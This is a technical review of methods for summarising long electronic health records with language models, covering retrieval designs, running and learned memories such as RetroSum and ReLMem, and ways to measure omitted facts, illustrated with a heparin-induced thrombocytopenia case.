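Searching for evidence on both sides is the idea most worth borrowing, because the heparin case requires a search for evidence against a diagnosis. The Stanford test by Cahoon and colleagues includes a real example of a model omitting such evidence. When asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported two episodes linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions at which the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal.

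Organising a record by event and date should also carry over. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system that stores a cancer patient's history as a graph of events, for use in meetings where specialists discuss treatment. On 30 patients, the system did about as well as keyword-based RAG on facts such as smoking status. On previous surgery, which required reconciling several mentions over time, the system scored 96.7%, compared with 36.7% for RAG. The gap might have been smaller if RAG had used embedding search instead of keywords.

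Other parts of EHR-RAG fit summaries less well. A model can judge whether it has enough evidence for one prediction, but it can't tell whether a summary is missing a reaction that was never retrieved. Stopping when the evidence suffices would make more sense for each field of a form. Keeping only the five latest values could also hide an important change. If the hospital measured the heparin patient's platelets daily, by day 14 the model would have only the counts from days 10 to 14, without the fall from 210 to 84.

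The time score would also need to change for notes. It uses the date of the entry, so an old diagnosis copied yesterday would count as recent.

### CLI-RAG: searching by type of note and section

*CLI-RAG* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) searches by the structure of the notes to write a progress note for a hospital visit. It draws on information scattered across 15 types of note in MIMIC-III, a dataset in which only 8.56% of visits have a progress note.

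1. The software cuts each note at its section headings, then divides long sections into overlapping chunks. It labels each chunk with the visit, date, type of note, section and position. Text without a recognised heading gets a label of its own.
2. A global search asks fixed questions, such as "What symptoms did the patient report?", of all the notes from the visit. It combines keyword and embedding scores, removes near-copies, and moves chunks that mention symptoms up the ranking.
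3. A local search then asks further questions within each type of note that the global search found useful. The questions differ by type.
4. The model receives the chunks in order of note type, section and position, and writes a note with four standard parts: the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan.

The section labels solve one of the chunk-boundary problems, because an entry far down a long allergy list keeps its "Allergies" heading. The local search uses separate questions for each useful type of note, so one type is less likely to crowd out the others. But if the global search misses a type altogether, the local search won't cover it.

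Each search covers only one visit. Earlier visits reach the model through a summary of the previous note, so a drug reaction from ten visits ago reaches it only if every note since then includes the reaction.

Keerthana and Gupta tested the system on 1,108 visits by 56 patients, using Llama 3 70B and Mistral-7B. They compared the generated notes with real ones by shared wording and embedding similarity, and checked that the generated notes had all four parts. They also used Mistral-7B as a judge, and it chose Llama's notes over the doctors' notes in 96% of cases. None of these measures checks whether the notes omit important facts from the record.

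Keerthana and Gupta measure "temporal consistency" as the average cosine similarity between consecutive notes for the same patient, which could even reward a loss of history. Llama's notes scored 0.877 and the doctors' real notes 0.807, which they regard as an improvement. But a system that produced the same note at every visit would score a perfect 1, even though the next note should change when a test rules out a diagnosis. Keerthana and Gupta also write that both models beat the real notes, but their table gives Mistral 0.825 and the real notes 0.913.

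### Five copies of one note

This example shows how spreading the selection can help. The query is "Has the patient had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia?", and the budget is five chunks. In this version of the heparin case, doctors copied the suspected diagnosis into four more daily notes before a specialist ruled it out. The similarity scores are invented.

| Day | Type of entry | Text | Similarity | Plain ranking | Spread selection |
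|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Progress note | "Platelets 84, were 210. Probable HIT." | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 to 12 | Four progress notes | Copies of the same text | 0.88 to 0.89 | Yes, all four | No |
| 12 | Consultation | "SRA negative. Not HIT, platelets fell due to sepsis." | 0.81 | No | Yes |
| 8 | Medication | "Stopped heparin, switched to argatroban." | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Medication | "Started heparin." | 0.62 | No | Yes |
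| 14 | Laboratory | "Platelets 190." | 0.55 | No | Yes |

Plain ranking fills all five places with one fact, so the summary will probably report HIT. The spread selection takes the most similar chunk from each type of entry in each week. With the same budget, it gives the model the treatment, the suspicion, the negative test and the recovery.

This rule would fail if the specialist had written the correction in a progress note. A copy of "Probable HIT" from the same week would score higher and take its place. Removing copies before ranking would help, but a filter based on cosine similarity, like the one in CLI-RAG, could discard the correction as a duplicate. If a doctor copies a long paragraph and changes only "Probable HIT" to "HIT ruled out", the two versions may have almost the same embedding.

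### What happens when copies are removed

Matching the text itself is safer, because a changed sentence no longer matches. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested TRACE, a tool that deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. It identifies this text partly from the record software's logs of where text came from. TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in 1,000 patients' records, an average of 220,167 tokens per patient.

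The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the original and shortened notes of two groups of patients. With the shortened notes, average F1 rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients, so the deleted text had added almost nothing to the extraction. The researchers did not test summaries.

Keeping the first copy also preserves a fact's original date, which would make time-based ranking more accurate. But it could harm the latest-notes method, which relies on copied text for old facts.

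Copies may not help the model much, even when there is room for them. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) gave small models up to five documents about fictional events. Extra copies of one document did not significantly improve the answers, while different documents containing the same answer made them 17% to 47% more accurate. Unlike the notes in the heparin case, the documents never contradicted each other. Ross and colleagues cite earlier research in which repetition swayed models when sources disagreed, so five copies of "Probable HIT" may sway the model as well as take up space.

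Spreading a search over time does not reliably find more on its own. In a second experiment, Sahoo and colleagues had five methods each select 50, 100 or 200 pieces of evidence from the records of five cancer patients. With 50 pieces, ranking by similarity alone covered 47.6% of the three-month periods that contained data, while an even spread over time covered 95.2%. Yet the model filled in only 21.8% to 29.1% of the milestone dates across all methods and limits, and no method consistently did best. A method that penalised chunks for resembling those already chosen also had no clear advantage.

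Five patients are too few to show that the methods are equally good. The experiment also used one broad query for the whole course of the disease, while Sahoo and colleagues' main system uses 13 narrower ones for topics such as surgery and pathology. An even spread draws evidence from most or all periods, but with a vague query it may still pick the wrong evidence from each. The researchers have not yet compared broad and narrow queries on the same budget.

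## Running summaries and learned memory: RetroSum and ReLMem

Searching a record always leaves some of it unread. A system can instead have the model read every visit once and compress what it reads. The simplest way to do this is a running summary, which the model updates after each visit:

Sₜ = M(Sₜ₋₁, vₜ)

M is the language model, vₜ is everything recorded at visit t, and Sₜ is the summary after that visit. The model never needs all the visits in its context window at once, so it can summarise a record of almost any length even if the window is small. It also processes each visit with some information from the earlier ones, unlike a system that processes segments in parallel.

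### How a dropped fact becomes unrecoverable

Suppose a patient comes in with pneumonia, and a routine blood test shows a calcium level of 10.9 mg/dL. This is slightly above the upper limit of normal, about 10.5, and causes no symptoms, so the model leaves it out of the summary.

| Visit | What the record contains | What the model adds to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pneumonia. Calcium 10.9, no symptoms. | "Pneumonia, treated" |
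| 3 to 8 | Check-ups for diabetes and blood pressure over six years | Changes in medication |
| 9 | Kidney stones. Wrist broken in a minor fall. Calcium 11.1. | "Kidney stones, wrist fracture, high calcium" |

At visit 9, the doctor wants to know why the patient's calcium is high. The two most common causes are an overactive parathyroid gland, which is usually benign, and cancer. A level that has been slightly high for six years points strongly to the gland. But the model writes the ninth summary from the eighth summary and the notes of visit 9, and neither contains the old calcium result. A new blood test can't replace that result because it measures only today's level.

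Leaving the calcium out at visit 2 was reasonable. The system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the question will be, a problem that Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) call the "write-before-query barrier" in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*.

A fact that gets into the summary can still be lost in any later rewrite. If each version has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it lasts through the eight versions from visit 2 to visit 9 is 66% (0.95⁸). At 99% per version, the chance is 92%. The actual odds vary from fact to fact, and an allergy under its own heading is much more likely to be kept than a stray laboratory value. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), the first details lost in summarising are exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions.

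The hospital still has the original notes, so it could summarise the whole record again after each visit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents rarely do this with their own histories. With Claude Fable 5, summarising 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13, and the summary would take about 26 minutes to write. That is a long wait for an agent that may need an answer every few seconds, but a patient may not return for months. A 1,000-token patient summary would also take far less time to write, and would cost little more than the $8 for reading the record. For many patients, the hospital could therefore afford to rebuild the summary occasionally, and each rebuild would be another chance to include the calcium result.

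### What running summaries lose in tests

Zhu and colleagues measured these losses in AI assistants that had to remember facts over 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The facts concerned topics such as budgets, diets and project decisions, and none came from patient records. The table compares a running summary with plain RAG over the original text. "Facts lost" is the share of facts no longer in memory at the end, and "outdated answers" is the share of changed facts for which the model gave an old value.

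| Model | Summary: facts lost | Summary: outdated answers | RAG: facts lost | RAG: outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 56% | 0% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 13% | 0% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22% | 36% | 0% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60% | 35% | 0% | 56% |

RAG lost nothing because it stores the original text, although a search may still miss a fact. It gave outdated answers more often because an old value and its replacement look alike in a search. A running summary can overwrite the old value when the new one arrives, which is its main advantage for records such as medication lists. Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5, even though it is the newer model.

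The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model that has to rewrite a large amount of accumulated text shrinks it in one step to a much shorter and less informative version.

Telling the model what the summary is for may not be enough to make it keep the right information. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and explained that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did much better in the same amount of space. A patient's history has fewer items and more structure, but "Has this patient ever taken lisinopril?" is also a question about whether an item is on a list.

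A running summary also carries the model's own mistakes forward. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested this on 2,000 intensive care stays, in which a model repeatedly estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator. Seeing its previous assessment made the estimate worse in 46.2% of cases and better in 30.3%, and raised the estimated risk by 9.5 percentage points on average. The model was barely better than chance with or without its previous assessment, so the result is weak evidence about models that are good at the task.

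### RetroSum: summarising with a look back

In *AgentEHR*, Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that one-way summaries work especially badly for patient records, because everything in a record concerns the same patient and an early finding may matter only in light of a later one. Their method, RetroSum, is for an AI agent that searches a patient's database, as Duke's Scout does. It summarises the agent's interaction history, a series of turns that each consist of a search and its result.

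After every ten turns, the model writes a new summary:

Sⱼ = M(recent turns, Sⱼ₋₁₀, earlier turns, question)

The recent turns are the last ten, and Sⱼ₋₁₀ is the previous summary. Including the earlier turns lets the model reconsider results it overlooked the first time. The agent keeps all its raw turns and adds the latest summary to them, replacing the previous one.

*ReSum* (2025), which Liao and colleagues use for comparison, replaces the working history with the summary. The table shows what the model receives under each method if both summarise every ten turns.

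| Stage | ReSum | RetroSum |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 10 | Question, all turns so far | Question, all turns so far |
| Turns 11 to 20 | Question, first summary, turns since 10 | Question, first summary, all turns so far |
| Writing the second summary | First summary, turns 11 to 20 | First summary, turns 1 to 20 |
| Turns 21 to 30 | Question, second summary, turns since 20 | Question, second summary, all turns so far |

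Suppose the agent sees the old calcium result at turn 6, leaves it out of the first summary, and finds the kidney stones at turn 17. Under ReSum, the calcium result disappears after turn 10, and the agent has to think to search for it again. Under RetroSum, the result is still in the history, and the model can put it in the second summary.

RetroSum keeps every turn, so it does not shorten the prompt. Liao and colleagues do not explain what happens when the history outgrows the context window. They report that RetroSum's scores for diagnoses stayed high when they cut the window from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens, while the other methods got worse. A typical history would probably not fit in 8,000 tokens, so the system must have dropped something.

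### Scores on AgentEHR

Liao and colleagues built the AgentEHR benchmark to test such agents. The agent has about 20 tools for searching a patient's database and looking up the permitted answers. The benchmark's six tasks are to predict the patient's diagnoses, laboratory tests, tests for infection, drugs, procedures and next hospital unit. The main set has 515 to 589 cases per task from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The histories average 850 to 3,240 entries, depending on the task, and cover about a year or more.

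The table shows F1 averaged over the six tasks. ReAct is a standard agent that keeps its history without summarising it. The last column adds an "experience memory" of lessons the model wrote down after working through 100 training cases per task and comparing its answers with the correct ones.

| Model | ReAct | ReSum | RetroSum | RetroSum with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
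| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.213 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.243 | 0.261 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 | 0.288 |

RetroSum scored higher than both alternatives with every model, but all the scores were low. For the two strongest models, its lead over an agent with no summary was only about 0.01. Grok did worse with one-way summaries than with none, which supports the argument that such summaries discard useful facts.

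Liao and colleagues advertise gains of "up to 29.16%". That figure compares Qwen3-30B with ReSum and includes the experience memory. Looking back accounts for a gain of 19%, and the lessons from solved cases for the rest. (The gain for Qwen3-235B in the same table is larger, at 50%, mostly from the lessons.)

The researchers also tested the two halves of the method separately on Qwen3-30B. ReSum scored 0.164. Letting the agent keep its raw history raised the score to 0.188, letting only the summariser look back raised it to 0.180, and doing both raised it to 0.196. ReAct also keeps the raw history but scored 0.159, so the agent did best with both the raw history and a summary to guide it. Looking back barely helped on a set of rarer conditions, where RetroSum scored 0.151 and ReSum 0.149.

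RetroSum also used fewer input tokens on the diagnosis task, about 420,000 per case compared with 700,000 for ReSum and 2.06 million for ReAct, because it finished in fewer turns. It usually needed 20 to 40 turns, while ReSum often ran to the limit of 100. Liao and colleagues think ReSum's agent kept searching for facts that its summaries had lost.

### A summary of a search

RetroSum can restore only what the agent has already found. If the agent has not opened the telephone note about lisinopril, the note is in neither the raw turns nor the summary, so looking back cannot recover it. The full record remains in the database, so a later search can still find the note.

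The paper's worked example of a diagnosis task gives little evidence for the look-back. The agent spends its first nine turns planning and reading descriptions of the database. The only summary, at turn 10, is a plan of what to look up and contains no facts about the patient. The agent then reads the discharge summary, which already lists the main diagnoses, and answers at turn 20. It leaves out "fluid and electrolyte disorders", one of the correct answers, although it had retrieved sodium levels of 127 to 130, well below normal, and these were in the full history when it answered.

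### ReLMem: a memory made of numbers

*ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed-size memory for each patient and replaces it after each visit. The memory consists of keys and values, like those in a model's key-value cache, rather than words. The standard memory has 1,024 slots, which take up as much space as 1,024 tokens of ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do a prediction task using complete histories, then froze it. The system updates the memory in four steps:

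1. The frozen model reads the full text of the new visit, with the old memory in its cache as if it were earlier text.
2. The software adds 1,024 special memory tokens after the visit. These can draw on both the old memory and the new text.
3. The model computes keys and values for the memory tokens, with the help of small trained additions called adapters that work only at those positions.
4. These keys and values become the new memory, and the system discards the old memory and the text of the visit.

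Mₜ = KV(memory tokens | Mₜ₋₁, vₜ)

This has the same form as a running summary, so a fact that drops out cannot return. The difference is that training teaches the model what to keep. It minimises the sum of two errors:

L = L(prediction) + 0.1 · L(alignment)

The prediction error is large when the model, using only the final memory, gives a wrong answer. The alignment error measures how far the memory departs from the full history along the way. As the model reads the next visit, it looks up information from its cache. The software performs the same look-ups on the compressed memory and on an uncompressed cache of the whole history:

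L(alignment) = ‖O(memory) − O(history)‖² / ‖O(history)‖²

Each O is the list of numbers the look-ups return, and the result is averaged over several layers. If the memory returns the same information as the full history, the error is zero. Training began with patients who had at most four earlier visits, and longer histories came later.

Without the alignment error, F1 on the main task fell from 61.9 to 47.7 out of 100, and without the prediction error it fell to 0.4. Starting with short histories added about one point.

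### Accuracy and cost

The main task was to predict which classes of drug a patient would receive in the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, given the patient's earlier visits and the diagnoses and procedures of the current one. The test covered 300 patients from MIMIC-IV, who averaged 9.2 earlier visits. KVzip and CCM-merge are other ways of compressing the cache.

| What the model had of the earlier visits | Average size, in tokens or slots | F1 |
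|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35,279 | 62.2 |
| ReLMem | 1,024 | 61.9 |
| CCM-merge | 1,024 | 57.3 |
| KVzip | 1,024 | 52.5 |
| Written running summary | 1,026 | 19.0 |

ReLMem nearly matched the full history with 2.9% of the space. Repeated updating seems to have lowered the score only slightly, because a version that rebuilt the memory from the whole record at every visit scored 0.8 points higher. On a second task, predicting the diagnoses at the next visit, a larger Qwen model scored 36.3 with the full history and 35.4 with ReLMem.

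The comparison that gave the written summary its low score favoured ReLMem. Meng and colleagues trained ReLMem for this task but only prompted the model that wrote the summaries. The model that made the predictions had learned from complete, structured histories, but was then given prose. With ReLMem's memory of a different patient, it still scored 37.1, almost twice its score with a written summary of the right patient, so the format must explain much of the gap. A fair test would also train the predicting model on written summaries.

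ReLMem reduced peak GPU memory from 17.4 to 9.2 gibibytes (GiB). Adding a visit took 0.34 seconds, compared with 0.47 for the full history, and a prediction took 6.5 seconds instead of 8.1. Meng and colleagues do not report memory use or timings for written summaries. Writing a 1,000-token summary after every visit would probably take far longer than 0.34 seconds, because the model takes several seconds to produce much shorter answers.

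ReLMem saves GPU memory but not disk space. Each patient's learned memory takes up about 151 megabytes, while the text of an average history in the test would take up about 0.14 megabytes, assuming four characters per token. A hospital with 100,000 patients would need about 15 terabytes to store their memories, in addition to the original records.

Like the EHR-RAG tests, this one provides little evidence about rare facts. Drug classes tend to repeat from one stay to the next, and cutting the memory to 128 slots lowered F1 by only 2.8 points, so the task probably needs little of the history.

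Meng and colleagues also tested ReLMem on 170 patients with histories of up to 69 visits and about 200,000 tokens. ReLMem scored 62.2 and the full-history method 62.7, but the full-history method was given only the shorter original records. The result shows that ReLMem keeps working over more updates than it was trained on, but not that it matches a model given all of a very long record.

### Reading and correcting the memory

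Neither study tested summaries written for clinicians. RetroSum writes its summaries for the agent's own use, and ReLMem's memory produced lists of drug classes and diagnoses. No doctor judged whether either method kept the information a doctor would need.

A clinician can read a written summary, notice that an allergy is missing and add it, but this is much harder with a learned memory like ReLMem's. For one patient with 15 earlier visits, ReLMem failed to predict heart failure, which the full-history method got right, and wrongly predicted a heart attack that belonged to an earlier visit. It also correctly predicted diabetes and depression, which the full-history method missed. Nobody can read the memory to see whether the heart failure had been lost from it or the model had failed to use it. Asking the model wouldn't settle this, because its answer would come from the same memory.

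RetroSum's experience memory is readable, but two of its lessons are wrong about the diagnosis code F17.200, which stands for nicotine dependence. One describes it as cocaine-related and the other connects it with barbiturates. Anyone who knows the codes can spot and fix this, whereas the same mistake in a learned memory would show up only as a pattern of wrong predictions.

Instructions are also easier to change when the memory is in words. Meng and colleagues' prompt for the written summaries told the model to keep allergies and adverse reactions. ReLMem has no such instruction and learns to keep whatever improves its predictions. ReLMem also needs a separately trained memory for each task, and the stored numbers work only with the model that produced them, so a hospital that changes models has to process every record again. *Chain of Summaries* (2025), a study of web pages, points out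 that any model can use a plain-text summary and people can check it.

These are good reasons to prefer a written summary when it affects treatment, even if a learned memory turns out to keep more of the patient's history. A learned memory makes more sense for frequent predictions on limited hardware, where developers can measure the errors over many patients.

A written memory can also keep the facts it replaces. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAM, which stores short written facts in two lists, one for the patient's current state and one for history. When a new fact makes an old one out of date, STAM moves the old one to the history list with the reason and a link to any replacement. In the heparin case, "probable HIT" would move to the history list when the negative test arrived, and a doctor could still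 see why the team had stopped heparin.

Tracking which facts are current addresses a common failure. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCache*, sorted the errors of eight systems that answered questions about long hospital histories. Outdated facts were the largest category for seven of them, at 54% to 80% of errors. When asked for a patient's latest result on a blood-clotting test, three systems gave an earlier value from the same stay, 102.8 seconds. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds.

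STAM is still far from reliable at detecting when a new fact replaces an old one. In one test, it found 53.9% of these cases, compared with 28.6% for simpler rules. It was also tested with GPT-5 answering questions on four sets of patient histories, some of them artificial. STAM beat plain RAG on three of the four sets, but did worse on three than giving GPT-5 as much of the original record as would fit.

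## Omissions: why missing history goes unnoticed and how it can be measured

In a July 2026 article, Roberts and colleagues argue that omissions will hold back clinical AI tools more than hallucinations will, and that missed retrieval will be the main cause.

### Why omissions may be the harder problem

Their argument has four steps.

1. A reader can check a false claim by opening the source it cites.
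2. A missing fact has no sentence in the summary, and so no citation to open.
3. To find it, the reader would have to go through the patient's full record, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.
4. Search methods improve more slowly than language models, so hallucinations will become rarer sooner than missed retrieval will.

Citations protect readers only if they check them, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few do. When nobody checks a claim, an error in it is as dangerous as an unnoticed omission. An omission can also make a wrong claim look well supported. In the heparin case, the summary leaves out the later test, and Roberts and colleagues count such outdated information as an omission.

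The claim about slow progress in search is the weakest step in the argument. The example given is TREC-COVID, a 2020 competition in searching research papers about the pandemic. A basic system from the 1960s won the first round, but newer methods were clearly better by the third, when developers had the task-specific data needed to tune them. DR.EHR's gains from medical training suggest that newer methods also need such data to search patient records. Better language models can also improve a search directly by writing better queries.

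Roberts and colleagues partly agree with this. They expect longer context windows to reduce omissions, but they expect records to grow as hospitals exchange more data. In the tests described earlier, neither repeated search nor a full context window reliably prevented omissions.

Roberts and colleagues base their claim that clinicians overlook omissions on interviews that the lead author is still conducting. All eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer brought them up. All then agreed that omissions were a significant concern. The sample is small, and agreeing with an interviewer's suggestion is weak evidence of how worried they are. Roberts and colleagues also know of no large study of the harm omissions cause, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring omissions. Their warning that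 omissions may "quite literally be a silent killer" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

### Omissions when the whole text fits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the full doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Because the models received the whole note, retrieval could not have caused any omissions. The notes averaged about 800 words and were all under 3,500 tokens. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the note.

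GPT-4, the better of the two models, omitted relevant information from 47% of its summaries and hallucinated in 42%. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur, followed by scans. The hallucination rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because these notes had names and other details blacked out to protect privacy. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that reviewers described, the model had filled in a blacked-out passage.

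A senior physician scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, both below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience. Two omissions could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement. The worst error was a hallucination, in which the model attributed vertigo to a likely stroke when the patient had a migraine.

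GPT-4 is now very old, but *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists the results of a newer evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This appears to be the study of AI-written discharge summaries mentioned earlier alongside Duke's trial. Stanford University (2026) describes that study as a pilot at its own hospital.

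| Model and task | Summaries with an omission | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, emergency visits | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-4, emergency visits | 47% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clinical summaries | 25% | 2% |

The tasks and reviewers differed, so the last row is not directly comparable with the others. But hallucinations fell much faster than omissions between the two models that summarised the same notes, and they had almost disappeared in the newer evaluation. This supports the view that omissions will be harder to eliminate. It also suggests that better retrieval would prevent only some omissions, since the UCSF models omitted facts from a note they had received in full.

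People leave things out too, as the completeness scores in Duke's trial of Scout showed. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) found that a language model's summaries of hospital stays were at least as complete as physicians' summaries but contained more hallucinations. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and its reviewers found a significant omission in one of the clinicians' summaries.

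### Where a missing fact was lost

To find out why a fact is missing from a summary, a hospital needs a copy of the prompt. If the fact was in the record but not in the prompt, the search missed it or the token limit cut it. If it was in the prompt, the model left it out when writing the summary. An agent, or a system that splits the record, uses several prompts, so the hospital has to keep all of them. A fact may have been in an earlier prompt but not in the one used to write the summary.

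Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) give examples of both kinds of loss in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. In 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego tested an early version of Epic's summary tool, which was limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. One physician complained that the limit "restricted summary to only 2 notes", a problem that a larger token budget could have fixed. Another found that a summary left out tests for a possible kidney transplant, which a larger budget could not have fixed because the tests were mentioned in one of the summarised notes.

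In written comments on 147 summaries, the physicians mentioned missing information 46 times, token limits 27 times and hallucinations or errors 5 times. They may not have noticed every omission. Some also criticised summaries they had rated as good, so a hospital that collects only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will learn of even fewer omissions.

Suppose clinicians decide that a summary should contain 20 facts from a patient's record. The search retrieves 15 of them, and 12 reach the summary.

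- Recall at retrieval is 15 / 20, or 75%.
- Recall at writing is 12 / 15, or 80%.
- Overall recall is 12 / 20, or 60%, which equals 0.75 × 0.80.

Of the eight missing facts, the search missed five and the model left out three. A perfect search would raise overall recall to 80%, if the model still used 80% of the facts despite the longer prompt, while a model that used everything it received would raise it to 75%. The hospital should therefore look at the search first, but neither improvement would be enough on its own. One summary is also far too little to judge a system by, because with only 20 facts the 95% confidence interval for overall recall runs from about 39% to 78%.

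The example counts facts, not notes, and this matters because a search that returns one of ten identical notes has a recall of 10% for notes but may have lost no facts. Myers and colleagues took a similar approach for antibiotics, where the search missed useful information for 32% of medications.

Some facts missing from a summary were never in the source. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) studies AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded conversations with patients. It compares the drafts with therapists' own notes, which contain things the therapist saw, felt or measured but never said aloud. The paper reports recall separately for facts that the transcript supports and facts that it does not, because only the omission of a supported fact can be the model's failure. A test of record summaries should likewise separate facts in the record from those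 that a specialist knew but nobody wrote down.

### Making the list of required facts

These calculations require a list of what the summary should contain, and researchers in information retrieval call the items on it nuggets. Each nugget is one small piece of information, such as "lips swelled on lisinopril", so that an assessor can decide whether the summary includes it. A compound item such as "lisinopril caused swelling and the patient stopped taking it" is harder to score, because a summary may contain only half of it.

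Copying the facts from a doctor's existing summary takes little effort but can carry over the doctor's omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one important way, with an average of 10.7 important differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The clinicians may have sensibly left out some of the missing facts, because a good note need not repeat everything the patient said.

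A list can also be too narrow, because a question may have more than one reasonable reading. Cahoon and colleagues took 100 of the questions from their Stanford test and wrote answers for other reasonable readings of each, such as a different period or clinical focus. Physicians accepted at least one other reading for 87 questions. When the researchers scored each model's answer against the reading that suited it best, average recall rose by 0.12, though the models still omitted facts. This is the most generous way to score, but it shows that a single reference answer can make a system look worse than it is.

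The facts also differ in importance. A summary with 19 of 20 required facts has a recall of 95%, even if the missing one is the patient's reaction to lisinopril. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes an evaluation in which models covered most low-stakes items but often left out critical ones, such as a warning against a dangerous treatment. It proposes capping the total score when a critical item is missing, however many other items are present.

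A cap works only if the people or models grading the facts agree on which are critical. In a test by Fox and colleagues, two models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.18. With a written guide it was 0.66, although that test used a different pair of models and different details. A hospital that weights its list should write down what makes a fact critical before anyone sees the summaries.

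### Pooling results from several searches

Search researchers rarely have time to judge every document, so they use pooling. They run several search systems, combine the top results from each, and have people judge only those. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of TREC-COVID, explains that most scoring methods treat every unjudged document as irrelevant.

This can make recall look too high. Suppose three systems search a patient's record and assessors find 24 relevant passages in the combined results. A system that returned 18 of them has an apparent recall of 75%. If the record contains six more relevant passages that none of the systems found, its true recall is 18 / 30, or 60%. All three systems could miss a passage like the telephone note about lisinopril.

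Pooling can also score new methods too low. If the earlier systems all used keywords, an embedding search may return relevant passages that nobody judged, and those passages would count as mistakes. Including very different systems in the pool reduces both problems. For patient records, though, each patient needs a separate pool, and Roberts and colleagues consider it infeasible for every hospital to build these pools for every new tool.

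### Planting facts in a record

A tester who puts a fact into a record knows that it is there. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) used this method to test how well models handle long text, inserting one medical fact, such as a dose of morphine, at the start, middle or end of French texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The model had to classify a given fact as present or absent. Absent facts followed the same sentence pattern as the inserted ones but had different details, so recognising the topic was not enough.

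A hospital could adapt this method by putting the lisinopril note into copies of real records, varying its date (one, five or nine years back), its wording and whether later notes repeat it. The prompt would then show whether the search found the note, and the summary would show whether the model used it. The model should have to produce a summary rather than answer a question about lisinopril, because the question would identify what to look for.

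Planted facts take little enough effort to test in hundreds of records, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A planted sentence stands out if its style is unusual, while a real drug reaction often leaves other traces, such as a new prescription on the same day. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in consultation notes and found that 32% were stated in more than one place. A single planted sentence closely resembles a fact recorded in one telephone note and never copied, but not a diagnosis that doctors mention every week.

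### Reading the whole record

A full chart review is the most direct way to find what a summary missed, but it also takes the most work. Zhao and colleagues point out that reading every patient's record by hand does not scale, even for building a test set. Reviewers also make mistakes. In the heart failure study by Verma and colleagues, physicians who had the record but no summary answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, taking about ten minutes per patient.

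Reviewers who know that something may be missing still overlook a lot. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to mark important content missing from summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Without help, the clinicians marked only 50.4% of the omissions that a language model had identified earlier, and took 11.4 minutes per review. The source texts in the two collections averaged 52 and 115 sentences, far less than a long patient record. Two reviewers working separately on a few records would produce a better list of omissions, and planting facts in records could then extend the test to many more patients.

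### Checks that only verify what was written

All 12 facts in the worked example's summary could be true and correctly cited. A check of the written claims would then find no errors, even though the summary contains only 60% of the facts it should. ChatEHR's count of unsupported claims and Scout's citations also fail to detect omissions.

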